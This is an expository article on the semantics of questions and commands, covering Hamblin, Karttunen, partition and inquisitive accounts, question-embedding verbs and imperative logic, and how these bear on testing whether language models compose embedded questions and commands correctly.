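# Whether language models correctly compose the meanings of questions and commands, and how to test it

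## What it means to compose the meaning of a question or a command

"The door is closed", "Is the door closed?" and "Close the door" all concern the same state of affairs, a particular door being closed. They differ in clause type, or grammatical form. The first is declarative, the second interrogative and the third imperative. Only the declarative can be true or false. Semantics, the study of meaning in linguistics and philosophy, developed mainly around declaratives. Most tests of language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, also use declaratives, checking whether a model's output separates true statements from false ones. But people mostly type questions and commands. A model may reply well to both and still get their meaning wrong when they are part of a longer sentence, such as "Ben wonders whether the door is closed" or "Ann told Ben to close the door".

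### Truth conditions and composition

The truth conditions of a statement are the circumstances in which it would be true. Semanticists usually model them as a set of possible situations. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, give an example in which John can only have zero, one, two or three cats. The meaning of "John has at least two cats" is the set containing the two-cat situation and the three-cat situation. One sentence entails another when every situation in its set is also in the other's, so "John has three cats" entails "John has at least two cats".

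Composition means working out the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts and the way they are joined. If a door can be closed or open and a lamp can be on or off, there are four possible situations. "The door is closed" is true in two of them (set D), and "The lamp is on" is true in two (set L). The word "and" takes the overlap of the sets, D ∩ L, so "The door is closed and the lamp is on" is true in exactly one situation. The word "not" takes the situations outside a set, so "The door is not closed" is true in the two situations outside D. A reader with these rules can understand sentences that nobody has said before.

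The philosopher David Lewis applied the method to single words. In *General Semantics* (1970), he treated the meaning of a verb like "grunts" as a function that takes the meaning of a name and returns the meaning of a sentence. "Believes" takes the meaning of a sentence and returns the meaning of a verb phrase. Lewis also insisted that translating English into a notation doesn't explain its meaning, since one can translate a sentence into symbols without knowing when it would be true. Likewise, a language model that rewrites "Close the door" as a logical formula shows that it can translate the command, but not that it can compose the command's meaning.

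Merrill and colleagues used the set-of-situations picture to respond to doubts that a system could learn meaning from text alone. They proved that if writers choose at random among the sentences they believe, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as the text "x x". One could therefore recover entailment from a model that had learned these probabilities perfectly. They extended the proof to writers who weigh informativeness against brevity, but doubted that the models of 2022 estimated the probability of rare text well enough for this to work in practice. The proof does not cover questions and commands, because it assumes that every sentence denotes a set of situations.

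### Force

Force is what a speaker does with a sentence, such as asserting, asking, ordering or promising. It is easy to confuse with clause type because the two often go together. In *Semantics for Nondeclaratives*, Boisvert and Ludwig (2008) assign clause type, for which they use the older word "mood", to sentences and force to acts of utterance. "My coffee cup is empty" is declarative, but a customer can use it to get the cup filled. "Tell me what time it is, please" is imperative, but a speaker can use it to ask a question. An actor who shouts "Close the door" on stage uses an imperative sentence but gives nobody an order.

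Users of chat assistants vary the form of their requests in the same way. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, classify "Translate the song", "Can you translate this song?", "I need this song translated" and the fragment "translate song" as ways of making the same request. A model that handles all four well has learned something about force, but this doesn't show how it would treat the same clauses inside a longer sentence.

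### What to do with sentences that are neither true nor false

A command such as "Close the door" is neither true nor false in any situation. The survey article *Semantic theories of questions* (2019) identifies the same problem for questions as one of the two basic issues that any theory of them faces. Philosophers have responded in three general ways.

Lewis preferred to paraphrase questions and commands as statements, so that the existing semantics for statements applies to them without change. He proposed that "Be late!" means the same as "I command you to be late", and "Are you late?" the same as "I ask you whether you are late". The method also covers "Who is Sylvia?", which becomes "I ask who Sylvia is". As a result, commands have truth values. If I say "Be late!" and you arrive on time, I have still spoken truly, because I did command it; I would speak falsely only if I were, say,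 play-acting. Lewis saw no harm in this, but he declined to treat ordinary statements the same way. Someone who says "I declare that the Earth is flat" speaks truly, since they do declare it, whereas "The Earth is flat" is false. *A performadox in truth-conditional semantics* (1980) argues more generally that a theory that puts a hidden "I state that" in front of ordinary statements must either leave them uninterpreted or give them the wrong truth conditions.

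Boisvert and Ludwig object to the paraphrase even for questions and commands. "That's a lie" is a possible reply to "I hereby ask you whether you are awake" but makes no sense as a reply to "Are you awake?". Their better argument is about "If you're going to the store, buy some milk", which becomes "If you're going to the store, I hereby direct you to buy some milk". A speaker who says "I hereby direct you to buy some milk" either gives an unconditional order or gives none, while the original gives an order that binds you only if you go. Moving the preface to the front does not help, because you could satisfy "I direct that if you go to the store, you will buy some milk" by deliberately staying at home, which would not count as obeying the original.

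Another tradition splits a sentence into its content and its force. The German logician Gottlob Frege wrote that a yes-no question contains a thought and a request to acknowledge it as true or reject it as false (translated in Davies 2022, *Frege, Sentence-questions, Questions, and Thoughts*). The English philosopher R. M. Hare split commands in the same way. He rewrote "Shut the door!" as "Your shutting the door in the immediate future, please" and "You are going to shut the door" as "Your shutting the door in the immediate future, yes" (reproduced on the philosophy blog The Grice Club, 2011). He called the shared part the phrastic and the "please" or "yes" the neustic. Hare hoped to do logic on phrastics alone and add the neustics afterwards, but he conceded that this would still require deciding which neustic the conclusion takes when the premises have different ones (quoted in *Inferential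 Validity and Imperative Inference Rules*, 1969).

The split works very well for our three door sentences, but Lewis could not see how to extend it to questions with "who" or "which", where there is no complete content to share. The shopping sentence is also a problem. If the imperative form of "buy some milk" marks the giving of an order, the speaker has ordered you to buy milk whether or not you go out. If the form loses this function inside a conditional, the sentence means "If you're going to the store, you will buy some milk", which is a prediction. Boisvert and Ludwig conclude that clause type must contribute to a clause's meaning even when no one uses the clause to perform the matching act.

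They therefore give questions and commands their own kind of meaning, parallel to truth. A command such as "Close the door" is obeyed if the addressee makes the corresponding statement, "You will close the door", true with the intention of fulfilling the command. Someone who takes out the rubbish by accident has not obeyed an order to do so. A yes-no question is answered if the addressee says the corresponding statement or its negation with the intention of answering the question. These conditions combine with truth conditions by ordinary rules. For example, "If you are tired, go to bed" is fulfilled exactly when this conditional holds: if "you are tired" is true, then "go to bed" is obeyed.

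This rule handles the shopping sentence. It is less clear how it applies to "Ben wonders whether the door is closed", where nobody asks an addressee anything. Taken literally, the rule also counts a false "yes" as an answer, so it cannot by itself determine what Ben must have got right in "Ben knows whether the door is closed". Other theories leave out the addressee. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen distinguish the interrogative sentence and the act of asking from the question itself, an abstract content that many theorists identify with a set of possible answers. For commands, one comparable idea is that the content is an entry on the addressee's to-do list.

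### Why embedding is the demanding test

All three approaches can handle "Is the door closed?" on its own, but their predictions differ when the clause is part of a larger sentence. The same is true of hypotheses about a language model.

Developers train chat models to answer questions and carry out instructions. If a model reads "The door is closed" and then "Is the door closed?", it could reply "Yes" because it composed the meaning of the question, or because it followed a cruder rule of finding the matching statement and confirming it whenever the user's text looks like a question. A habit of treating every input as something to answer or act on would also serve a chat model well in ordinary use. When Šekrst and Karlić sampled English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, 977 of 1,000 from 2023 and 984 of 1,000 from 2025 were requests for information or for some task. Users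 chose which conversations to share, so the sample is not a cross-section of all use, but the imbalance is so large that good replies to bare questions and commands are weak evidence of composition.

When a question is embedded, meaning that an interrogative clause sits inside a larger sentence, the clause alone no longer determines how to reply. "Ben wonders whether the door is closed" is a statement about what Ben is thinking, and it can be true whether the door is open or closed. "Ben knows whether the door is closed" is also compatible with either, but it implies that Ben has the right answer. "Ben knows that the door is closed" implies that the door is closed. To reach these different conclusions, a reader has to combine the meaning of the verb with the meaning of the clause.

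A sentence can similarly report a command without issuing it. "Ann told Ben to close the door" is true if Ann gave the order, even if Ben refused, and the reader is not being told to do anything.

| Sentence | What a competent reader takes from it | What the reply habit produces |
|---|---|---|
| Is the door closed? | Someone is asking about the door | An answer about the door (right) |
| Ben wonders whether the door is closed. | Ben has an open question | An answer about the door (wrong) |
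| Close the door. | The reader is to close the door | Compliance (right) |
| Ann told Ben to close the door. | Ann gave Ben an order | Compliance (wrong) |

Frege had already noticed in 1892 that such clauses need separate treatment. In the text that Davies translates, a clause after "command" or "request" stands for a command or a request, and one after "doubt whether" stands for a question; none of them stands for a truth value. (Scholars still dispute whether Frege at that date took a yes-no question to express a thought as well.)

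Sentences with embedded questions or commands can also have indirect force. A friend who remarks that Ben wonders whether the door is closed may be hoping that you will go and look, so a model that volunteers the answer has not necessarily misread the sentence. The tester needs a follow-up question with a definite answer, such as whether Ben has already made up his mind. Embedding also rules out only the most obvious alternative explanation. A model could still be following a crude rule, such as "ignore whatever comes after *told*".

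### Behaviour, representation and use

Researchers can use a language model's activations as evidence, as well as its replies. The model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which takes in lists of numbers and passes new ones to the next. These numbers are the activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained to read some property off them. For example, researchers might record activations for a few thousand sentences, label each sentence by whether it asks the reader something, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. Much of this work has looked for truth directions, which are directions in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. "Is the door closed?" has no truth value, so a researcher who wants to probe for its meaning must first decide what the label should be, and that depends on the theories above.

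Evidence about a model can bear on three claims, which are easy to run together:

- *The model behaves correctly.* After "Ben wonders whether the door is closed", it denies that Ben has made up his mind, and it does so across many verbs and wordings.
- *The model represents the meaning internally.* Its activations differ systematically between "wonders whether" and "knows whether", in a way that carries over to sentences the probe has not met.
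- *The model uses that representation.* Its replies depend on the difference that the probe picks up.

A model may behave correctly by using a shortcut, so correct behaviour does not show that it represents the composed meaning. Even when a probe finds that meaning in the activations, the information may play no part in the output, so researchers need an intervention, a change to the activations, to test whether the model uses it. They could shift the activations for "Ben wonders whether the door is closed" towards the pattern typical of "knows whether", then ask again whether Ben has made up his mind. If the model uses the representation, its reply should change from "no" to "yes", while its replies about who Ben is and which door he has in mind should stay the same.

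## Theories of what questions mean and how verbs embed them

Theiler (2014), in *A Multitude of Answers*, treats embedded questions as a controlled way to study what questions mean, because a statement containing one is true or false. When someone asks "Who left?" aloud, a good reply depends partly on why they want to know. With "Dora knows who left", one can ask what Dora must know for the sentence to be true. If "who left" has the same meaning in both places, as compositional theories assume, the result is also evidence about the question asked aloud.

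Most theories start from the philosopher C. L. Hamblin's 1958 proposal that knowing what a question means is knowing what would answer it, just as knowing what a statement means is knowing when it would be true. The theories differ in which answers they include in a question's meaning and in what form.

A small example shows the differences. Ann, Ben and Cem each either left or stayed, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. Each situation's label gives the initials of those who left, or 0 if nobody did, so the eight are ABC, AB, AC, BC, A, B, C and 0. "Ann left" is true in ABC, AB, AC and A.

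### From lists of answers to resolving information

In 1973 Hamblin identified a question with the set of its possible answers. "Who left?" means a set with three members: that Ann left, that Ben left and that Cem left. Ordinary composition produces this set with one change to the rules, which is to let every expression denote a set, usually with a single member. "Who" denotes the set of people under discussion, and combining "left" with each of them gives the three answers. "Did Ann leave?" has two answers, that she left and that she did not. Theories that split a sentence into content and force had no content for questions with "who", and Hamblin supplied one. But his set is the same in all eight situations, so it doesn't show which answers are correct, and a theory of "Dora knows who left" needs that information.

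The linguist Lauri Karttunen (1977) therefore kept only the true answers. In situation AB, "who left" denotes the set of two propositions, that Ann left and that Ben left. Dora knows who left if she believes everything in the set. In situation 0 the set is empty, so Karttunen added that she must then believe that nobody left. This account suits both "know" and "depend", since if Gus's plans depend on who left, they depend on who really left.

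Theiler describes two problems with the resulting account of knowledge. Someone who wrongly thinks that all three left believes both true answers, so on this account they know who left. And someone can know who left without knowing that Cem stayed. The restriction to true answers also causes problems for other verbs. Two people can agree on who left while both are wrong, so "agree" needs the false answers that Karttunen excluded.

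In the 1980s, the semanticists Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof replaced the list of answers with a partition, a division of the situations into cells that do not overlap. Two situations share a cell if the question has the same complete answer in both. A different set of people left in each of our eight situations, so "Who left?" has eight cells with one situation each. "Did Ann leave?" has two cells of four: {ABC, AB, AC, A} and {BC, B, C, 0}. Knowing the answer means having beliefs that rule out every situation outside the actual situation's cell. "Finn knows who left" and "Cem stayed" now together entail that Finn knows that Cem stayed, provided Finn knows who the candidates were. A partial answer can also be defined as one that rules out at least one cell. For example, "Ann left" partially answers "Who left?" because it rules out four of the eight cells.

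However, the partition account recognises only complete answers. "Who left?" and "Who stayed?" divide the eight situations in the same way, so the account gives them the same meaning. Yet Dora might be better at predicting who will leave than who will stay, which would make no sense if the two clauses meant the same. (Theiler takes the point from the linguists Sigrid Beck and Hotze Rullmann.) Irene Heim showed in 1994 how to get from Karttunen's answers to the partition. In AB, the conjunction of his true answers is "Ann and Ben left". The set of situations in which that same conjunction would be the full list of true answers is {AB}, the partition cell. Karttunen's answers can't be recovered from the cell, because {AB} is the same whether the question was about who left or who stayed.

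Inquisitive semantics, a framework that Groenendijk, Ivano Ciardelli, Floris Roelofsen and others have developed since about 2009, starts from information instead of answers. An information state is the set of situations that somebody's information leaves open. Our eight situations give 2⁸ = 256 such states, including the empty state. The meaning of a question is the set of states that resolve it, which by convention always includes the empty state. Under the definition in *Inquisitive Action Logic* (Ciardelli, 2026), a state resolves the yes-no question "whether p" exactly when p has the same truth value in every situation in the state. So {AB, ABC} resolves whether Ann left, but {AB, B} does not. A state that resolves a question still resolves it when information is added, so one can describe the whole set by its largest members, called alternatives.

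Theorists can analyse "Who left?" in two ways. If only a full list counts as an answer, the alternatives are the eight single situations. If one name is enough, the alternatives are Hamblin's three answers plus "nobody left". Sæbø (2019), in *Inquisitive Semantics*, works through both options with eight situations of his own. Asking which of three languages a woman speaks normally calls for a full list, but knowing of one person with a towbar can be enough to know who has one.

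| Account | "Who left?" | "Did Ann leave?" |
|---|---|---|
| Hamblin | 3 possible answers | 2 possible answers |
| Karttunen, in situation AB | 2 true answers | 1 true answer |
| Partition | 8 cells of one situation | 2 cells of four situations |
| Inquisitive | 9 resolving states (full list) or 39 (one name) | 31 resolving states |

Inquisitive semantics gives statements and questions the same kind of meaning. "Ann left" denotes the set of information states that establish it, and this set has one alternative, while a question's has several. A single rule for "know" then covers both "knows that Ann left" and "knows whether Ann left". The rule requires the subject's information state to belong to the set that the clause denotes. The framework can represent both the full-list and the one-name version of a question, but it doesn't determine which one a speaker means.

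### Who counts as knowing who left

Suppose AB is the actual situation. Dora knows that Ann and Ben left and has no view on Cem, so her information leaves open AB and ABC. Emil also knows that Ann and Ben left, but wrongly thinks that Cem did too. Finn is right about all three. Gus knows that Ann left and has no view on the others.

Roelofsen, Theiler and Aloni (2015) define the three traditional readings of a sentence like "Dora knows who left". On the mention-some reading, she must know at least one true answer. On the weakly exhaustive reading, she must know every true answer. On the strongly exhaustive reading, she must also know, for each false answer, that it is false. Since a talk by Benjamin Spector in 2005, semanticists have also discussed an intermediate reading, on which she must know every true answer and believe no false one, but may be unsure whether some false answers are true.

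| "X knows who left" | Mention-some | Weakly exhaustive | Intermediate | Strongly exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora (no view on Cem) | true | true | true | false |
| Emil (wrong about Cem) | true | true | false | false |
| Finn (all three right) | true | true | true | true |
| Gus (knows only about Ann) | true | false | false | false |

The wording of the question affects which reading comes to mind. Moyer and Syrett (2018) observe that the classic examples of mention-some readings are questions with "where", while those that demand a complete list have "who". A traveller who knows one shop that sells Italian newspapers knows where to buy one. But few people would say that Gus knows who left if he knows of only one of several people who did.

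The newspaper example also shows that false beliefs can matter when one answer is enough. Uegaki (2019), in *The semantics of question-embedding predicates*, retells a case by Benjamin George. Newstopia sells Italian newspapers and PaperWorld does not. Alice and Bill both know about Newstopia, but Bill wrongly believes that PaperWorld sells them too, while Alice has no opinion about PaperWorld. "Alice knows where one can buy an Italian newspaper" seems true, but the same sentence about Bill does not. If these judgements are right, the "true" for Emil in the mention-some column is too generous. However, some speakers told Uegaki that they would be less sure about Bill if he knew a hundred such shops and was wrong about one.

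Alice and Bill have the same knowledge of the form "knows that" and differ only in a false belief. George's case therefore threatens what Phillips and George (2016), in *Non-Reducibility with Knowledge wh*, call the reducibility thesis, that whether a person knows the answer to a question depends only on which answers they know. Dora and Emil are a similar pair, and the thesis requires the same verdict on both. Because much of the argument had rested on theorists' own judgements, Phillips and George (2018), in *Knowledge wh and False Beliefs*, tested this sensitivity to false beliefs experimentally.

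Experiments are needed for the other readings too, because the strongly exhaustive reading entails the intermediate one, which entails the weakly exhaustive one. People should therefore accept the sentence about Finn whichever reading they have in mind, and only cases like Dora and Emil can distinguish the readings. Cremers and Chemla (2016), in *A Psycholinguistic Study of the Exhaustive Readings of Embedded Questions*, provided the best-known data. Spector and Egré (2015), in *A Uniform Semantics for Embedded Interrogatives*, credit them with experimental evidence that "know" allows the intermediate reading, on which Dora passes and Emil fails. *Children's exhaustive readings of questions* (2017) cites the same work as evidence that "know" is ambiguous between all three exhaustive readings. The 2017 study found that five-year-olds were sensitive to the different readings of French *savoir*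 ("know") but tolerated weak readings more than adults did.

Cremers and Chemla tested only two embedding verbs, both in English, according to a University of Graz project description, *Exhaustiveness in embedded questions across languages*. The choice of verb probably matters. Many semanticists had argued that "surprise" favours the weakly exhaustive reading, because Dora can be surprised by who left even if she has no thoughts about who stayed. But a workshop handout by Romero reports that Cremers and Chemla found strongly exhaustive readings under "surprise" as well. Theorists still disagree widely about which readings are possible. Spector and Egré list some who accept only strongly exhaustive readings, some who assign different readings to different verbs, and some who think that every reading is available in principle.

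The four people are therefore not equally useful for testing a language model. On every reading, Finn knows who left. Gus does not, unless knowing one name is enough, and most people would probably say that Emil does not either. There is no agreed answer for Dora, so a model's answer about her can show which reading it applies but cannot count as a mistake.

### Three classes of verbs

Verbs differ in the clauses they accept. "Know" takes both "that Ann left" and "whether Ann left", and semanticists, following Utpal Lahiri (2002), call such verbs responsive. "Wonder" takes only questions and is called rogative. "Believe" takes only "that" clauses and is called anti-rogative. "Dora wonders that Ann left" and "Dora believes whether Ann left" are therefore ungrammatical.

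Some responsive verbs, such as "know", "remember" and "discover", are veridical with questions, meaning that the subject must have the true answer. Others, such as "agree on" and "be certain about", are not, so Dora can be certain about who left and be wrong.

Uegaki gives a reason to doubt that "know" is two verbs that sound alike, one taking "that"-clauses and the other taking questions. In "Alice knows that Ann left, and Bill which other girls left", a single "knows" serves both halves of the sentence, which would be odd if each half needed a different verb. The pattern also recurs in other languages. In Japanese, for example, the counterparts of "know", "realize" and "report" take both kinds of clause.

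If "know" is one verb, a theory must explain how it combines with the meanings of both statements and questions. On Hamblin's account, these meanings have different semantic types, because a statement denotes a set of situations and a question denotes a set of such sets. The traditional solution is an adapter that turns an embedded question into its true answer before "know" applies. "Dora knows who left" then means that Dora knows the true answer to "Who left?" George's newspaper case is a problem for the simplest version, because the adapter passes on only a true answer, so the theory has no way to include the condition on false beliefs.

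The verb "care" is another problem. "Alice cares that Mary left" presupposes that Alice believes Mary left. "Alice cares which students left" doesn't require her to believe that any particular student left, since she may want to find out. If the question turned into an answer first, she would have to believe that answer. George's own solution was to give each responsive verb two linked components of meaning, one for what the subject must know and one that rules out false beliefs. This accounts for the newspaper example, but Uegaki shows that it makes the same wrong prediction about "care".

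### Why "believe whether" is ungrammatical

A difference in type is not enough to explain why "believe" cannot combine with "whether Ann left". "Believe" needs the meaning of a statement, and "whether Ann left" has the meaning of a question. But if the adapter can turn that question into an answer for "know", it should do the same for "believe", and "*Dora believes whether Ann left" should mean that Dora believes the true answer.

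Uegaki (2015), in *Content Nouns and the Semantics of Question-Embedding*, avoids this by reversing the adapter so that it turns statements into questions. On his account, "know" always takes a question, so a "that" clause becomes a question with a single possible answer when it combines with "know". "Believe" takes only statements, and no adapter turns questions into statements, so "believe whether" fails.

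Uegaki supports the difference in type with evidence from nouns. If John believes the rumour that Mary left, he believes that Mary left. But he can know the rumour that Mary left without knowing that she left, and the same is true of "report" and "predict". So the verbs that accept questions are the ones for which the inference fails. "Tell" is a possible exception, because "John told me the rumour that Mary left" can imply that he told me she left.

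The adapter should also turn "that Ann left" into a question for "wonder", so Uegaki has to explain why "wonder that Ann left" is unacceptable. The explanation relies on the verb's meaning. Someone who wonders about a question is undecided about at least one of its possible answers but believes that one of them is true. Both conditions can hold for "whether Ann left". But "that Ann left" has only one possible answer, so the subject would have to believe it and be undecided about it, which is a contradiction whatever the clause says.

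Theiler, Roelofsen and Aloni (2019), in *Picky predicates*, doubt that differences in type can explain why some verbs do not take questions. "Claim" and "assert" do not take questions while "announce" and "state" do, and it is hard to find an independent reason to give such similar verbs different types. They find the argument from rumours inconclusive. They instead give every clause the inquisitive type, so that types allow any verb to combine with any clause, and look to the meaning of "believe" to explain why it does not take questions.

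It starts from a property called neg-raising. "Dora does not believe that Ann left" normally conveys that Dora believes Ann did not leave, not just that she lacks the belief that Ann left. One explanation is that "believe" presupposes, or takes for granted, that the subject has an opinion, so Dora believes either that Ann left or that Ann did not. If she does not believe that Ann left, she must then believe that Ann did not.

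When the clause is a question, as in "Dora believes whether Ann left", the sentence would assert that Dora's information resolves the question, meaning that she either believes Ann left or believes Ann stayed. But the verb already presupposes exactly this. (The presupposition would also hold if her beliefs conflicted with every answer, but the answers to a yes-no question cover all eight situations, so no consistent beliefs could do this.) The sentence can therefore never add anything to its presupposition, whoever the subject is and whatever the question is about.

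Theiler and colleagues adopt Jon Gajewski's proposal that speakers perceive such systematic emptiness as bad grammar. "Every tree is a tree" is also empty, but replacing one "tree" with a different noun makes it informative. A sentence with "believe whether" stays empty whatever nouns or names it contains. The explanation extends to "think", "expect", "want" and "seem", which are also neg-raising, but not to "claim", "assert" or "fear", which are not.

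Sæbø objects that the argument depends on the answers covering every possibility. The alternative question "whether Ann left or Ben left", which asks which of them left, omits the situations in which neither did. If Dora believed that neither left, the presupposition of "believe" in "Dora believes whether Ann left or Ben left" would be satisfied and the assertion would be false. The sentence would therefore not be empty, yet it is just as ungrammatical. Sæbø argues that the problem remains even if the question presupposes that one of them left. *Picky predicates* includes an extension for clauses with presuppositions, so the disagreement is about whether this kind of repair works.

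People also use some combinations of verbs and questions that linguists usually mark as unacceptable. "You won't believe who won!" is good English. Theiler and colleagues note that this sentence presupposes that the answer is true and that "believe" is no longer neg-raising in it, which fits their theory. Qing, Özyıldız and colleagues (2024), in *When can non-veridical preferential attitude predicates take questions?*, discuss attested examples of "hope whether" and "fear whether", many of them collected by Aaron White. They find that "hope whether p", where it occurs, always means "hope that p", and that verbs expressing a negative attitude, such as "fear", combine with questions more freely than "hope" does. A language model that accepts such sentences may have learned to do so from how people write.

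### Predicting one use of a verb from the other

Another issue is how the two uses of a responsive verb relate in meaning. Spector and Egré invent a verb, "shknow", that means "know" before a "that" clause and "wonder" before a question. Such a verb is logically possible, but it seems unlikely that a language would have one. They propose the generalisation, later called veridical uniformity, that a responsive verb is veridical with questions exactly when it is veridical with "that" clauses. For example, "know" is veridical in both uses, while "be certain" and "agree" are veridical in neither.

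The generalisation follows from a rule they give for all responsive verbs. Such a verb relates someone to a question exactly when it relates them to some possible complete answer, whether or not that answer is true. Dora knows whether Ann left if she knows that Ann left or knows that Ann stayed. Nobody can know something false, so the answer she knows must be the true one. Two people agree on whether Ann left if they agree that she left or agree that she stayed, even if they are wrong. Any requirement that the answer be true comes from the verb, so the question clause need not add it.

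Verbs of communication seem to be exceptions to this generalisation. If Jack told Mary that Peter was the culprit, Peter may be innocent, but if Jack told Mary who the culprit was, it sounds as though he told her the truth. "Announce" and "predict" behave similarly. Spector and Egré reply that these verbs can be read with or without an implication of truth, whether they embed a statement or a question. They build on the philosopher Savas Tsohatzidis, who argued that questions after "tell" do not always imply a true answer. Their reply saves the generalisation for verbs like "tell", but it also means those verbs are not clear test items.

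"Learn" is an exception that is harder to explain away. Klochowicz, in *Investigating the properties of clause-embedding predicates in Polish*, points out that a pupil can learn at school that Benjamin Franklin was the first president of the United States without learning who the first president was. The Polish verb *dowiedzieć się* behaves the same way. He uses the real case of Constantin Reliu, whom the Romanian authorities had recorded as dead. A news report could say with irony that Reliu had learned that he was dead, but not that he had learned whether he was dead.

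Klochowicz proposes the weaker generalisation that, for every responsive verb, either the sentence with a "that" clause entails the one with the matching question, or the entailment runs the other way. "Learn" satisfies this, since learning who the first president was entails learning, of some particular person, that he was the first president. The proposal also allows for the Buryat verb *hanaxa* and the Turkish verb *bil*, which Roelofsen and Uegaki had identified as possible exceptions to their stricter rule that the sentence with a "that" clause always entails the one with the matching question. Klochowicz's database covers 48 Polish verbs and similar expressions, but it records one speaker's judgements, and he regards it as better suited to finding counterexamples than to confirming rules.

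Some verbs resemble "shknow". Uegaki cites Estonian *mõtlema*, which is close to "think" with a "that" clause and close to "wonder" with a question. Tagalog *magtaka* translates as "surprise" in one use and "wonder" in the other, and Klochowicz leaves open whether it breaks his weaker rule. The traditional adapter makes "shknow" impossible, because the verb would have to apply to an answer. Uegaki's reversed adapter and the inquisitive approach both allow it, so their supporters must find another way to explain why such verbs are rare. Theiler and colleagues suggest that such meanings may be harder to learn, and researchers have since explored this idea by training small neural networks on invented verbs.

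### Predictions that a test can use

On the partition account, "whether Ann left" and "whether Ann did not leave" mean the same, since both divide the eight situations into the four where she left and the four where she stayed. They also mean the same on the other accounts. Hamblin's set contains the same two answers for both, and on Ciardelli's definition "Ann left" has one truth value throughout a state exactly when "Ann did not leave" does. So "Dora knows whether Ann left" and "Dora knows whether Ann did not leave" should always have the same truth value, and the same holds for "wonders".

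"Hope" is an exception for speakers who accept it with "whether". If "hopes whether Ann left" means "hopes that Ann left", adding "not" reverses the hope. The accounts also disagree about whether "who left" and "who stayed" are equivalent. They are equivalent on the partition account but not on Hamblin's, and on the weakly exhaustive reading Dora can know who left without knowing who stayed, so a model that distinguishes them has not made an error.

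Another prediction is that "Dora knows whether Ann left" and "Ann left" together entail "Dora knows that Ann left." If Dora knows whether Ann left, her information lies entirely within one of the two cells. Because what she knows is true, that cell must contain the actual situation. If Ann left, it is therefore the cell of situations in which Ann left.

"Wonder" does not support the inference that the subject knows the answer. Sæbø gives the verb two conditions: the subject's information does not resolve the question, and the subject is entertaining the question. By the first condition, if Dora wonders whether Ann left, she does not know that Ann left, even if Ann did. Because of the second, "Dora doesn't know whether Ann left" does not entail that she wonders whether Ann left.

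| Premises | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Dora knows whether Ann left. Ann left. | Dora knows that Ann left. | Yes |
| Dora knows whether Ann left. | Ann left. | No |
| Dora wonders whether Ann left. Ann left. | Dora knows that Ann left. | No; the premises rule it out |
| Dora is certain about who left. Ann left. | Dora is certain that Ann left. | No; she may be certain of a wrong answer |
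| Dora knows who left. Ann left. | Dora knows that Ann left. | Yes, except on the mention-some reading |
| Dora knows who left. Cem stayed. | Dora knows that Cem stayed. | Only on the strongly exhaustive reading |

Inferences with "whether" are the safest test items because the dispute over exhaustive readings does not affect them. They also give one question, "Does Dora know that Ann left?", three different correct answers. After "Dora knows whether Ann left. Ann left", the answer is "yes". After "Dora wonders whether Ann left. Ann left", it is "no". After "Dora knows whether Ann left" alone, it is "cannot tell".

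## Theories of what commands mean and how they combine

Inferences with "know" and "wonder" have statements as premises and conclusions, so the usual definition of validity applies: the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Commands also seem to enter into valid arguments, though they are neither true nor false. Vranas (2011), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, imagines an exam with six questions and three instructions: answer exactly three questions, do not answer both question 3 and question 5, and answer at least one even-numbered question. A candidate can work out that the third instruction is redundant. There are only three odd-numbered questions, and the second instruction rules out answering all of them, so any three answers must include an even-numbered one.

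This conflict is called Jørgensen's dilemma, after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen, who described it in 1938. Either commands fall outside logic, despite examples like the exam, or logic needs a notion of validity that does not depend on truth.

*Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* accepts the first option. On this view, people reason about what given commands require them to do, and "According to the instructions, I must answer an even-numbered question" is an ordinary statement. Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, takes the second option. He points out that commands can also be joined by "and" and can contradict each other, as "Kiss me" and "Don't kiss me" do. He considers two substitutes for truth: satisfaction, which means that what is commanded happens, and bindingness, which means that the addressee has a reason to do it. The two give different results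 for the best-known puzzle about commands.

### Two tests for any account

In 1941 the philosopher Alf Ross asked whether "Post the letter" entails "Post the letter or burn it". The corresponding inference with statements is fine, since if you posted the letter, you posted it or burned it. With commands the inference looks wrong because the second command seems to permit burning the letter, a problem known as Ross's paradox. Anyone who posts the letter satisfies both commands, so the inference is valid if validity means that satisfying the first command guarantees satisfying the second, but not if validity must preserve what the addressee is required to do.

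The other test is free choice. A child who hears "Take out the trash or wash the dishes" normally infers that either chore will do. The ordinary logical meaning of "or" is only that at least one of two things holds, so a theory has to explain where the two permissions come from. It must also explain why these permissions can disappear. In an example from *A preference semantics for imperatives* (Starr 2020), a brother has already taken out the trash, so the child who discovers this now has to wash the dishes.

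A command with "or" may express the speaker's uncertainty rather than offer a choice. If you ask me the way to the library and I hesitate before saying "Either go right or go left", I may mean that only one way leads there and I have forgotten which. A fair test of free choice needs a context that rules out this reading, for example by adding "I don't care which".

Hare thought that Ross's inference was valid but misleading. Someone who says "The prize is in the garden or the attic" suggests that they don't know which, yet they can add "I know, because I hid it", so the suggestion is not part of the sentence's meaning. Hare thought the permission to burn the letter might be similar. Starr replies that this explanation relies on a rule that speakers should be as informative as they can, and on many theories commands do not give information. The natural equivalent for commands is to direct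 the addressee's actions as accurately as possible, which means getting right what is required and what is permitted. By that standard, "Post the letter or burn it" is wrong, not just vague. Theories that treat commands as a kind of statement can still use Hare's explanation.

### To-do lists

In 2004 the linguist Paul Portner proposed that "Close the window" denotes a property, which the addressee has if they close the window. In his account, rules of conversation add the information to what the speakers jointly assume when a main clause denotes a set of situations, and add the property to the addressee's to-do list when it denotes a property. Among the situations that are still possible, one ranks above another if the addressee has all the listed properties there that they have in the other, and at least one more. A cooperative addressee tries to bring about a top-ranked situation.

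Portner later extended the account to "or". "Post the letter or burn it" denotes a set of two properties, and both go on the list. He assumes that the addressee cannot have both properties, so the addressee must choose one. The account passes both tests, because "Post the letter" on its own does not put burning on the list.

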